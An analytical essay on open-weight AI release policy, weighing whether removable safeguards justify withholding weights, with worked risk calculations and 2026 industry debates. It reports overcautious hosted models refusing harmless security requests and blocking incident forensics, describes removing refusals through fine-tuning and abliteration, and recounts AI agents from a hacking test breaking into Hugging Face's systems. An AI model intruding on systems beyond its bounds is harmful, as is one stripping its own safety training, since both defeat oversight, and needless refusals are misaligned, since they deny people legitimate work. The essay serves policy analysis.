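In the formula, release changes only the share of attempts that safeguards block. In practice, it can also change how many people try and how much harm each of them does.

Someone who wouldn't ask a hosted model for help with a crime, because the host keeps records, might ask a model on their own laptop. The harm per attempt could rise too, because a scammer whom no host can trace or ban might keep operating longer. A more general version of the formula therefore calculates the harm separately for the hosted and released models, then takes the difference.

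In the earlier invented example, hosting blocks 90% of 1,000 attempts and each unblocked attempt does one unit of harm, so the hosted model adds 100 units. If release doubles the attempts to 2,000 and raises the harm of each to 1.5 units, and safeguards still block 10%, the released model adds 2,700 units. The difference is 2,600 units, more than three times the 800 from the simple formula.

People who attempt an attack only because of the release should be counted separately from those who would have tried anyway. The model only improves the second group's chances of success. But if an altered chatbot talked someone into an attack, the whole attack counts as the model's effect, even if all its technical advice was already available in a library. A zero in the second column of the formula therefore requires evidence about encouragement as well as information.

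Other dependencies make the simple formula overstate the harm from release. Defenders can also run open-weight models on their own machines with their own confidential data, which may reduce the harm from each attack. If that halved the harm per attempt in the example and nothing else changed, release would add 350 units instead of 800. Hosted safeguards also mostly stop unskilled people, so in a domain where only experts can do serious damage, the extra attempts that release allows may be less harmful than average.

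The multiplier also depends on whether an attempt means one request or one person's whole effort. A host that blocks 90% of requests stops fewer than 90% of people, because people can ask again. If each request had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, someone who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. After release that person would almost certainly succeed, so release would make them about 1.5 times as likely to succeed, rather than nine times. Account bans would lower the 65%, and a public jailbreak would raise it.

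Release also makes it much harder to count attempts, because nobody sees what people do on their own machines. Tse and colleagues suggest using the abuse that companies detect on comparable hosted models as a rough estimate. But if people make more attempts when nobody is watching, that estimate will be too low, especially for those who were most afraid of getting caught.

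## Whether removability is a reason by itself

Applying the multiplier reading requires estimates that often don't exist. On the independent-reason reading, the lack of estimates doesn't entitle a developer to publish the weights, because permanently giving up control of a model is already a reason not to.

The strongest version of the argument is that a developer who publishes a model's weights has only partly explored what the model can do. People can remove the refusals and use the model in any field, and the developer can neither see what they do nor take the model back if something goes wrong. The next developer then compares its own model with the published one and finds that its own adds little risk. Since nobody can show that the undiscovered harms are zero, a developer should publish only if the benefits are large enough to outweigh those harms too.

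### Who makes the case

Nobody seems to argue that removable safeguards are a reason against releasing a model that nobody expects to do any harm. The closest is the slogan "Open Model Weights are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", from a comment on the forum question *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*. The commenter presents it as convenient shorthand for a more careful concern.

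Casper and colleagues come close to making the argument without tying it to a specific domain. They write that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. But they conclude that the field needs better safety tools, and they count wider research and less concentrated power among the benefits of openness. *The Open-Weight Problem* makes similar points more strongly, but as part of an argument about biosecurity.

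Campaigners for a ban are hard to find too. More than a hundred companies recently signed an open letter in favour of open-weight AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blogger looked for leaders of the opposing side and found nobody who admitted to being one. Most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but they described that effect as collateral damage.

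Most people who make parts of the case therefore want better tools, more testing or limits on the most dangerous models. Their arguments are still worth considering separately, because each might show that removability matters even where nobody has demonstrated harm.

### Harms nobody has found yet

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a set of proposals for handling advanced AI, warns of a "capability overhang", in which people improve a model after release until it can do much more than the developer's tests suggested. They might train it further, connect it to a search engine or write better software around it. A developer that finds no dangerous ability before release therefore knows only that its testers didn't find one with the methods available at the time.

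This argument is flawed because it applies to everything. Nobody knows all the good uses of a new model either, and Kapoor and colleagues trace the benefits and risks of open-weight models to the same properties, such as the ease of adapting them. If unknown benefits and unknown harms are equally likely and equally large, they cancel out. Hosted models can also have undiscovered abilities.

A supporter can reply that tests tend to underestimate a model's abilities, because testers can easily miss an ability but seldom find one that the model doesn't have. It makes sense to leave a safety margin for this, and a wider one for a model that its developer can't later correct. But estimates of harm based on a model's abilities are often too high. Models that scored close to experts on biology tests gave the novices in the laboratory trial little measurable help.

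The margin should depend on how the model compares with those already released. If people have spent a year altering much stronger models and nothing terrible has happened, a new weak model is unlikely to cause serious unexpected harm. There is no such record for the most capable model yet released, so undiscovered harms are a good reason for caution about it. The reason is that the model might enable those harms, rather than that its safeguards can be removed.

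### A decision that can't be reversed

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer hosting a model can publish its weights later, but cannot undo the release once it has published them. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* adds that the developer also cannot ensure that existing copies receive safety updates.

A reader of the newsletter Interconnects gave the example of jailbreaks found after release. Any model probably has at least one, and if the weights are public, nobody can ever fix it in every copy. This hardly matters to someone who has already removed the refusals, but it matters more to a company that has built an honest product on the model, because customers can use the jailbreak against that product.

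Being unable to reverse a decision is most harmful when the decision-maker would have learned something by waiting. Economists call the value lost by deciding early "option value."

Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit *B* in each of two years, beyond what people get from the hosted version. With probability *p*, the model also causes a harm *H* that appears only in year two. Hosting the model for one year would reveal whether the harm is coming.

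If the developer releases the model now, it can expect 2*B* − *pH*. If it waits, it gives up the first year's benefit and then releases the model only if the model turns out to be safe, so it can expect (1 − *p*)*B*. Waiting is better when

(1 − *p*)*B* > 2*B* − *pH*, which simplifies to *H* > *B*(1 + *p*)/*p*.

At *p* = 1%, the harm has to be more than 101 times the yearly benefit. The table gives the expected results for several sizes of harm at that probability.

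| Size of the harm | Release now | Wait a year | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50*B* | 1.5*B* | 0.99*B* | 0 |
| 101*B* | 0.99*B* | 0.99*B* | 0 |
| 150*B* | 0.5*B* | 0.99*B* | 0 |
| 300*B* | −1*B* | 0.99*B* | 0 |

In the row for 150*B*, the expected benefit of releasing now is larger than the expected harm, so a developer that had to choose between releasing now and never releasing should release. But waiting is better than either. The irreversibility argument correctly accounts for this, while an analyst who only asked whether the release does more good than harm would miss it.

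There is no case for waiting in two situations. If *p* is zero, no harm will occur, and a developer that waits loses a year's benefit for nothing. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same choice a year later and has also lost *B*. Between these extremes, the case depends on the chance that a year of hosting would reveal a real harm. If that chance is 50%, and the harm would strike in year two whenever the release happened, *H* has to exceed 201*B* to justify waiting.

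Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, partly because a developer can then watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. But a developer hosting a model sees what people do when they know they are being watched and the safeguards are working, which may be a poor guide to what they would do with an altered copy on their own computers. The developer could learn more by also testing the model with its safeguards off, which doesn't require any customers.

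The developer of an open-weight model may not have to delay its own release. The forum thread *Some thoughts on open-source AI* favours having open models trail the best ones by a year or two, so that the world can evaluate and prepare for big risks, and describes this as roughly the current situation. Recent estimates put the lag nearer four to eight months. Still, if similar hosted models have been in wide use for half a year without revealing a serious harm, an open-weight developer has already had some of the benefit of waiting. If open models catch up, the thread supports a compulsory disclosure period before release.

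Keeping a model hosted can also do permanent damage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists break-ins at the provider, political capture and service failures that hit many users at once. Withholding the weights also delays some groups more than others. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal, copy or buy something comparable in the meantime, while a small organisation trying to defend itself probably can't.

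Commey built a mathematical model that compares four policies: keeping the AI model hosted, giving selected defenders private access before release, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. In the illustrative starting case, early access for defenders did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both did better than permanent hosting. The ranking depended heavily on the assumptions. Permanent hosting was best in 7.7% of cases when the assumed values varied over a narrow range and in 32.3% when they varied over a wide one. None of the values comes from data, and the mathematical model assumes that waiting gives defenders time to prepare but that the developer learns nothing about the AI model in the meantime.

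Commey represents irreversibility as a one-time expected loss, kept separate from ordinary misuse so that the same harm isn't counted twice. If that expected loss is no larger for release than for hosting, irreversibility doesn't affect which policy comes out better. Being unable to recall a model makes a mistake more harmful, but this matters only if there is some chance of a mistake.

### Every domain at once

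Refusals for different kinds of request tend to disappear together, so one release exposes many domains of misuse. Nobody seems to have developed this into a full argument against release, though Tse and colleagues make the related point that a release reaches every kind of user at once. The argument would be that risks too small to worry about in any one domain can add up to a large risk.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm in each of ten domains, and the risks are independent. The chance that it causes no serious harm in any domain is 0.98^10, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of serious harm in at least one domain, even though the developer could truthfully say that harm was unlikely in each.

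The 18% is only as reliable as the 2% it was calculated from. If experts reached the 2% by testing the model and studying how attackers work, they have already done the domain-by-domain analysis that the multiplier reading requires. If they chose 2% only because nobody can rule harm out, 0.02% would fit the evidence equally well, and the total from ten such estimates would be 0.2%.

An analyst can also inflate the total by dividing the domains more finely. Splitting computer crime into phishing, ransomware, fraud and espionage, and giving each 2%, nearly quadruples the estimated risk from computer crime without any new evidence.

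The chance of any serious harm also depends on whether the ten risks are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, perhaps because they all depend on whether the model can carry out long plans without help, that chance would be only 2%, but the harm would occur in all ten domains. The expected number of domains harmed is 0.2 either way. The 2% case isn't necessarily safer, because a country that could cope with a wave of fraud might not cope with fraud, a cyberattack and an epidemic in the same year.

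Real risks probably lie between these extremes. A model that is good at one difficult kind of reasoning tends to be good at others, so risks in different fields tend to rise together. The correlation is imperfect because fields differ in their defences and in the equipment and practical skill needed to cause harm.

The argument works better as a criticism of narrow testing. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss and noted that they covered two of the three risk categories that OpenAI tracks under its safety policy. Good results in biology and hacking are weak evidence about persuasion or fraud. A developer should include some risk from untested domains in its estimate, but the amount has to be based on what it thinks the model might do in those domains, not on how many there are.

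### Losing sight of the harm

When people run a model on their own machines, the developer loses a source of evidence about harm as well as a way to prevent it. Casper and colleagues point out that the spread of open-weight models is hard to track, which makes their harms and benefits harder to weigh. This is a problem for anyone who insists on evidence of harm before restricting releases, because a release makes that evidence harder to collect.

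A clean record is weaker evidence against serious misuse for a released model than for a hosted one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is being put to some seriously harmful use. If a host would notice such a use 90% of the time, a year without any sign of it lowers the chance to about 1%. If the model is public and outsiders would notice only 20% of the time, a year without any sign of it lowers the chance only to about 8%.

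However, serious harm often comes to light without the developer monitoring for it. Victims report it, and police, banks and hospitals keep records. Investigators linked synthetic images of child sexual abuse to open-weight image generators even though no developer was monitoring how the generators were used. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) explains that offenders prefer such tools because they work offline, with few opportunities for moderation. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that some released models run on commercial platforms, which know what they are hosting and could share information with the developer.

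The post on Astral Codex Ten takes this confidence much further and argues for waiting until the first harms appear. Its author expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should alarm governments in time to prevent a huge one. Most bioterrorists have been ineffective, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Criminals who use open-weight models for hacking will probably do enough damage to get politicians' attention first.

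The author acknowledges a strong counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt an attack during the short period when models are only slightly dangerous. Another problem is that a ban after the first attack would prevent later releases but wouldn't remove the model the attacker used or any others already in circulation. The plan is safe only if nobody can do much worse with those models than the first attacker did.

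Harms are also hard to trace to a particular model. A bank may see that fraud has risen without being able to tell which messages a model wrote, let alone which model. Loss of monitoring is therefore a good reason to put less trust in an absence of reported harm and to spend more on finding out what people do with released models. But it only hides harm that exists, so if a model can't help anyone do anything dangerous, the developer loses little by being unable to monitor its use.

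### Small risks that add up

Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, share OpenAI researchers' concern that a series of minor releases could add up to a substantial risk. If 50 releases each carried an independent 0.5% chance of causing a new, serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm would be 22%.

Small risks can add up to a large one, but most releases don't add a new risk. Fifty near-copies of a weak model are together about as dangerous as the first alone, because an attacker needs only one of them.

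Another version of the argument is that opposing a fairly harmless release now could set a precedent that makes a dangerous one easier to stop later. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* objects that campaigners would have to start a big fight over something they don't much believe in, for an uncertain gain.

Governments and developers have ways to deal with accumulating risk that have fewer drawbacks. They can decide in advance how much total risk to accept and check periodically how much of it successive releases have used up. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews along these lines. Özcan and colleagues warn that a single serious misuse could end openness altogether, which gives supporters of open release their own reason to care about the total.

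### Proof of harm and expectation of harm

None of these arguments needs proof of harm in a specific domain. In the example about waiting, *H* could be an epidemic, a collapse of online banking or something nobody has imagined, because the calculation needed only the size of the harm and its probability. A person could estimate that probability from how often earlier models surprised their developers, without predicting which crime comes next.

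Each of these arguments still depends on an expectation of harm. If the probability of harm were zero, there would be no reason to wait, ten domains would be as safe as one, monitoring would have nothing to find, and any number of releases would add up to no harm. Irreversibility, breadth and invisibility affect how much a possible harm should worry a developer, but they don't make harm possible.

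The phrase "nobody has shown harm" can therefore mislead, because it can describe two situations. In one, there is reason to expect a model to do damage but no proof that it would, and removability can count heavily against release. In the other, there is no reason to expect any damage, so removability is no reason to withhold the weights.

A defender of the multiplier reading can accept all of this by using an expected value for the harm in each domain and adding an entry for domains nobody has thought of. The strict version, in which restriction requires demonstrated harm in a named domain, fails because it treats unmeasured harm as zero.

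*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* is a good example of reasoning from expectation. Its author considers a model that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and estimates that publishing the weights would kill around 100,000 more people a year on average than if only well-protected hosted models had that ability. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. The author thinks open-weight models of this kind would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year.

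These numbers are rough. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would account for 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase about three times as large, or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. The author admits to a lot of uncertainty, especially about how many competent bioterrorists exist. Although none of this is proven, it would be strange to deny that an honest estimate of this size gives a developer some reason to hesitate.

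The estimate doesn't settle what the developer should do either. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* puts the damage at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and its author doubts that the ordinary benefits of release are that large. But the author thinks that open weights help outside researchers work on preventing AI systems from escaping human control, and that this probably prevents more deaths than the release causes. The post therefore opposes campaigns against such releases, though it doesn't recommend campaigns for them. Someone who put less weight on AI takeover, or who thought, as one commenter did, that outside researchers made little use of the largest models, could accept the same estimate of 100,000 deaths and reach the opposite conclusion.

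The post also contains something closer to a reason that doesn't depend on weighing harms and benefits. Its author calls publishing a model that may have crossed this line "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless some impartial and legitimate body has made the decision. On this view, a company wrongs people by exposing them to a serious danger without their consent, even if it calculates that the benefits outweigh the harms. This moral position is reasonable, and it would make a permanent, uncontrollable release harder to justify. But it applies only when there is a serious danger, so it doesn't count against publishing a harmless model without anyone's permission.

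Some writers expect harm from later models rather than present ones. *Public Weights?*, a blog post from the period of Llama 2, accepts that models without safeguards may not yet make attacks easier, but says it is pretty likely that they will within a few years and that some "troll or committed zealot" will then use one. This prediction supports preparing rules for future releases. It does much less to show that publishing Llama 2 was a mistake, because Llama 2 does not become more capable when later models do.

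### Weak models and ordinary computers

The case against open weights could also have been made against personal computers in 1980. Nobody could list the crimes that people would commit with them, and manufacturers couldn't watch what buyers did or recall a machine that a criminal was using. The machines could be used in every field, and each generation was a little more powerful than the last. Computers did make new crimes possible, but hardly anyone now thinks that manufacturers should have kept the machines and only rented out time on them.

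The same difficulty arises with weak language models. If removable refusals and the developer's loss of control were enough reason not to release a model, they would rule out releasing even a model that runs on a phone and is too weak to do much harm.

The usual reply is to limit the argument to models above some level of general capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the dangers of open weights become acute once a model crosses critical thresholds, such as expert-level ability in virology, and calls it irresponsible to release one that can create weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues allow that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers and would base release decisions on demonstrated safety and the particular context.

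This reply keeps the argument from being absurd. A computer from 1980 did only what its owner could program it to do, whereas a capable model can supply some of the skill its user lacks. It is therefore reasonable to worry about undiscovered harms from such a model without having the same worry about a pocket calculator.

But the reply also changes the argument, because removability, irreversibility and loss of monitoring are the same below the threshold as above it. People who draw the line at a certain level of capability do so because models above it are more likely to cause serious harm. The threshold is a stand-in for expected harm, useful in practice because general capability is easier to measure than harm in every domain.

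OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows that where such a line belongs depends on what people know at the time. The company announced the model in 2019 but, as Commey recounts, waited 264 days before publishing the weights of the largest version. That was a fair precaution when nobody had seen what the public would do with a model that writes fluent text. Seven years later, similar caution over a model as weak as GPT-2 would make no sense, even though GPT-2 is no easier to recall now than it was then.

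General capability can also fail as a stand-in for dangerous capability. Some of the best-documented harm from open-weight models comes from image generators, which can't plan, program or explain biology, so a threshold of general capability would not cover them. Conversely, a model might score well on tests of general ability because it is good at mathematics and translation, yet be of little use to a criminal. Tse and colleagues partly avoid the problem by limiting their framework to models near the frontier in areas relevant to particular risks, but this again requires naming those areas.

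The software company CaseMark objects to a proposal for compulsory testing of all "sufficiently capable" models because it doesn't say who defines the phrase, who runs the tests or who pays. A small laboratory might be unable to afford a six-figure evaluation before each release, so a rule that sounds neutral could protect the largest companies from competition. The objection is compatible with having a threshold, but regulators could stretch a vague one to cover almost any model, which would bring back the original difficulty.

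### An honest description of the release

Removability does show, without any assumption about harm, that an accurate refusal rate can still give readers a false idea of what has become available. The rate describes only the version that the developer published, and anyone who wants to misuse the model will use one with the safeguards removed.

For this reason Bengio and colleagues want developers to test open-weight models in additional ways, beyond the methods they already use for hosted ones.

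*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four standards for testing open-weight models and applies them to 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

Describing a model as safe because of its safeguards, while knowing that users can remove them, is misleading even if the model turns out to be harmless without them. In this limited sense, removability is by itself a reason to test a model without its safeguards and to publish the results.

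The fact that a model's safeguards can be removed isn't by itself a reason to restrict its release. If a developer thoroughly tests the model without its safeguards and finds no serious danger, an honest report of the results favours release. If the tests reveal a danger, that danger is the reason to withhold the model. METR treated testing and release as separate questions in its review of gpt-oss. It assessed how OpenAI had tested an altered version of the model and explicitly left aside whether OpenAI should publish the weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* also separates the two. It recommends pressing companies to evaluate their models properly, keep their promises and be truthful about the dangers, but advises against campaigning to stop the releases themselves.

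Better tests would also help people who favour restriction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that deciding to withhold a model requires more confidence in the model's evaluation than current methods can provide. With poor tests, a developer cannot promise that release is safe or justify giving up its benefits.

Cost is the main objection to requiring such tests of every developer. A full attempt to train a model for misuse, like OpenAI's, takes specialists and a lot of computing. But stripping the refusals from a small model costs very little, and multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge are cheap. A developer that can't afford even those can at least state that it tested only the version with safeguards, and that anyone can remove the safeguards.

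## Legitimate uses of removal, and rules for release

Testing a model without its safeguards requires removing them, so critics of open release need the same techniques they worry about. These techniques also have legitimate uses besides safety testing. Removing safeguards can increase a model's benefits as well as its harms, so a rule about releases has to take both into account.

### What removal is good for

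Safety researchers depend on being able to remove safeguards. FAR.AI had to strip the Llama models of their refusals to show that the safety gap widens with model size, and OpenAI trained away gpt-oss's refusals before estimating how much the model could help an attacker. Tse and colleagues add that testers who have the weights can attack a model with the same public tools a criminal would use, which is more realistic than sending prompts to somebody else's server. But a laboratory can strip a model, test it and delete it without publishing it, so the benefits to research are a good reason to let people alter weights but a much weaker reason to let them distribute the altered models.

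Security teams have a more urgent use for models that don't refuse. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, from a test of their hacking ability. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading hosted models, but the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

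Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in the log inside the company.

The episode is good evidence for keeping a capable model under one's own control, but only indirect evidence for removing refusals. Hugging Face doesn't report altering GLM-5.2, and the unmodified version may have been willing to help. Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, later told a conference that an open model could be adapted to security research and quickly trained further, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. A defender whose open model refused could therefore modify it to help without asking anyone's permission. Wolf added that the same qualities help attackers.

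Hosts could solve part of the problem by approving known security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them, but those teams would still have to send their logs to another company. Although its business depends on open models, Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

Defenders need removal more directly when they simulate attacks. A firm that pays testers to break into its own network may want a model that will write a convincing phishing email or a working exploit. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models, along with regulated work and the analysis of sensitive data.

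Removal can also correct a model that refuses too much. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about computer security and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Someone with a model's weights can change its behaviour, while customers of a hosted model can only complain or switch to another model.

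Removing only some refusals is hard, however, because refusals of different harmful requests tend to disappear together. A hospital that wants its model to discuss overdoses frankly may end up with one that also writes malware. This matters little if only the hospital's doctors can use the modified model, but publishing it would increase the risk.

### Counting the benefits

The multiplier reading applies to benefits too. In an invented example, people in some field make 100 malicious requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, and intact safeguards block 90 of the malicious requests and mistakenly block 500 of the legitimate ones. Removing the safeguards lets all of these blocked requests through. Removal then does more harm than good if the average malicious request does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as the average legitimate one does good.

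The comparison might favour removal in computer security, where many honest people need help with attack code. It almost certainly wouldn't for requests about making a virus more contagious, because few people have a legitimate need to ask and the worst outcome is a pandemic. Supporters of removal therefore need evidence from particular domains as much as critics do.

They should also avoid counting the benefits of open weights as benefits of removing safeguards. Tse and colleagues list many benefits of open weights, such as keeping private data on a company's own premises, working without an internet connection, and adapting a model to a language that large developers neglect. None of these requires a model that will help with crimes. Most of the benefits of open weights would remain even if nobody could remove a model's safety training. Removal itself has smaller benefits, mainly for security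 professionals, researchers and people whose models refuse harmless requests.

### A company that sells models without refusals

Around the start of September 2026, a startup called Abliteration.ai launched a paid service based on its latest model, a version of GLM-5.3 from which it had removed the mechanism behind refusals. The company told customers that the model does offensive security work and testing that other models refuse, and that the original's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". The second claim is doubtful, because altered models in earlier experiments generally did worse on difficult reasoning.

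One of the founders has said that the service lets defenders move quickly by imitating bad actors, according to SC Media. Some security firms find such models useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune an existing model. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared the altered models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, warned that a grey market would grow around jailbroken versions of well-known models.

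A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company also offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own rules. But SC Media reported that it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. This undermines its best argument, that the service is for professional defenders, because it would lose few of the customers it says it wants by asking for proof of their profession.

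Such a service is also unusually easy to regulate. A government can require a company in Palo Alto to check identities, keep records and close the accounts of people who commit crimes, but it can't reach every copy of GLM-5.3. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center proposes obligations for companies that run models for others as well as for model makers.

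Duties like these are compatible with the multiplier reading if they depend on what the altered model can do. A rule covering every service that runs an altered model, however weak the model, would presuppose the independent-reason reading.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In the summer of 2026, the industry was divided over whether to restrict the weights themselves. The debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to American frontier performance, prompted the debate, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that American officials were considering barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

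On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. The copy Nvidia first circulated had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. OpenAI, Google and Amazon were among those that joined later.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts much of the case for concern. It says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control them after release, and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. It argues that prohibition is nevertheless the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use and relying on a handful of hosted models would create single points of failure. It also says that openness allows many people to examine models, find their weaknesses and develop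 safeguards.

Experience with safeguards so far supports about half of that last claim. Qi and colleagues were able to discover that two supposedly durable defences failed because the developers had published the protected models. Researchers also developed the data filters in *Deep Ignorance* using models whose weights they controlled. But finding a weakness in an open-weight model doesn't repair it. The letter compares open models to open-source software, where a discovered flaw leads to a patch that honest users want to install, but someone who removed a model's refusals on purpose wouldn't want to install better ones.

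The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If "demonstrated" means that the harm must already have happened, this is the strict version of the multiplier reading, which counts unmeasured harm as zero. It would allow the release of a model that tests show to be dangerous, as long as nobody has used it to hurt anyone yet. A more generous interpretation would count a convincing test as a demonstration, and this is plausible because the letter praises rigorous evaluation.

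Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic, and denied that the company had ever advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers. He thinks capable open models are potentially riskier than hosted ones, because guardrails and monitoring are difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he saw no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because the ban would cover legitimate businesses, which are unlikely to include terrorists and criminals.

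Amodei asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. (His other two proposals, restricting chip sales to China and stopping industrial-scale copying of models through their outputs, have little to do with removability.) He approved of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely. He also thought the tests should show whether open models pose an extra risk and whether developers can reduce it, and that neither question should "be decided in advance". This is the multiplier reading, since openness affects the decision only through the risk that testing reveals.

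He disagreed with the letter, denying that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter doesn't quite claim either. It says that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need comparable models, which could be true even if attackers gained more. His argument about biology is stronger. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. Giving defenders the same model does little to shorten that delay.

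Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models and would suffer if free models of similar quality became common. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, no matter who made the models, and has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late*. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to customers who want to run open models. Many smaller signatories build products on models that somebody else paid to train.

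Google and OpenAI are harder to classify. They signed the letter, but Axios points out that they still depend on the same closed-model business as Anthropic. Both also publish some open-weight models, and the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish more.

### Would compulsory tests restrict open models?

Amodei's critics suspect that compulsory testing would have the same effect as a ban. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". As Fortune (2026) reports the charge, Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models. Mishcon de Reya takes Anthropic's security concerns seriously but agrees that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

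CaseMark warned that cost could cause this. Exempting weaker models would remove most of the burden on small laboratories, and a government could pay the remaining cost if it wanted the tests enough.

The other way would remain even if testing were free. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 50 units of harm, and safeguards stop 90% of the harm when the model is hosted but only 10% after release. A model that would do 100 units of harm without safeguards does 10 when hosted and 90 when released, so its developer may sell access to it but not publish the weights. The same applies to every model whose harm without safeguards would be between about 56 and 500 units. Models below that range could also be released, while those above it could be neither hosted nor released.

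So the critics are right that an even-handed test can restrict open-weight release in practice. This isn't necessarily unfair, because people who download the model can do more harm with it. It would be unfair if the regulator assumed that hosted safeguards stop 90% of the harm instead of measuring how much they stop. If they stop only 50%, the band shrinks to between 56 and 100 units. British testers have jailbroken some hosted models within minutes for most kinds of harmful request, so an honest test would also expose weaknesses in hosted models.

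Amodei's post doesn't specify whether the tests should use a model as published or with its safeguards removed. That detail matters more than whether the tests are "mandatory", because a dangerous model that refuses harmful requests would pass a test of the published version.

Tests can also be part of a deal that increases openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes to protect leading developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the developers would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. This proposal presupposes the multiplier reading, as Amodei's plan does, but it would require developers to release models that pass.

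The article from the Combating Terrorism Center proposes a different kind of test, which would measure how well a model resists abliteration before open release. The results would be useful to a regulator. But according to the article, guardrails are probably removable in all open-weight models, so requiring models to pass the test would stop nearly every release, including those of models too weak to do harm. Such a broad requirement would need the independent-reason reading to justify it. If it applied only to models above a threshold of dangerous capability, it would fit the multiplier reading.

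### Three zones and a staged release

Tse and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for deciding when weights are safe to publish. Their framework defines "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking, biological threats and large-scale manipulation, and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the combination of where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the damage. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but not in one that doesn't.

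For hosted models, the third question concerns the system as the provider runs it, including its refusals and monitoring. For open weights, it concerns the worst case after tampering, so Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test a model's capabilities under hostile fine-tuning before releasing it openly. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and to try other ways of altering the model, such as merging it with another or compressing it. They say their lower capability thresholds for open-weight models could rise again if the user community proves good at finding and countering threats.

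The result places a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including the risk from uncensored or maliciously trained copies | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protective measures | Release in stages, restrict downloads to approved users, or host the model while evaluation continues |
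| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

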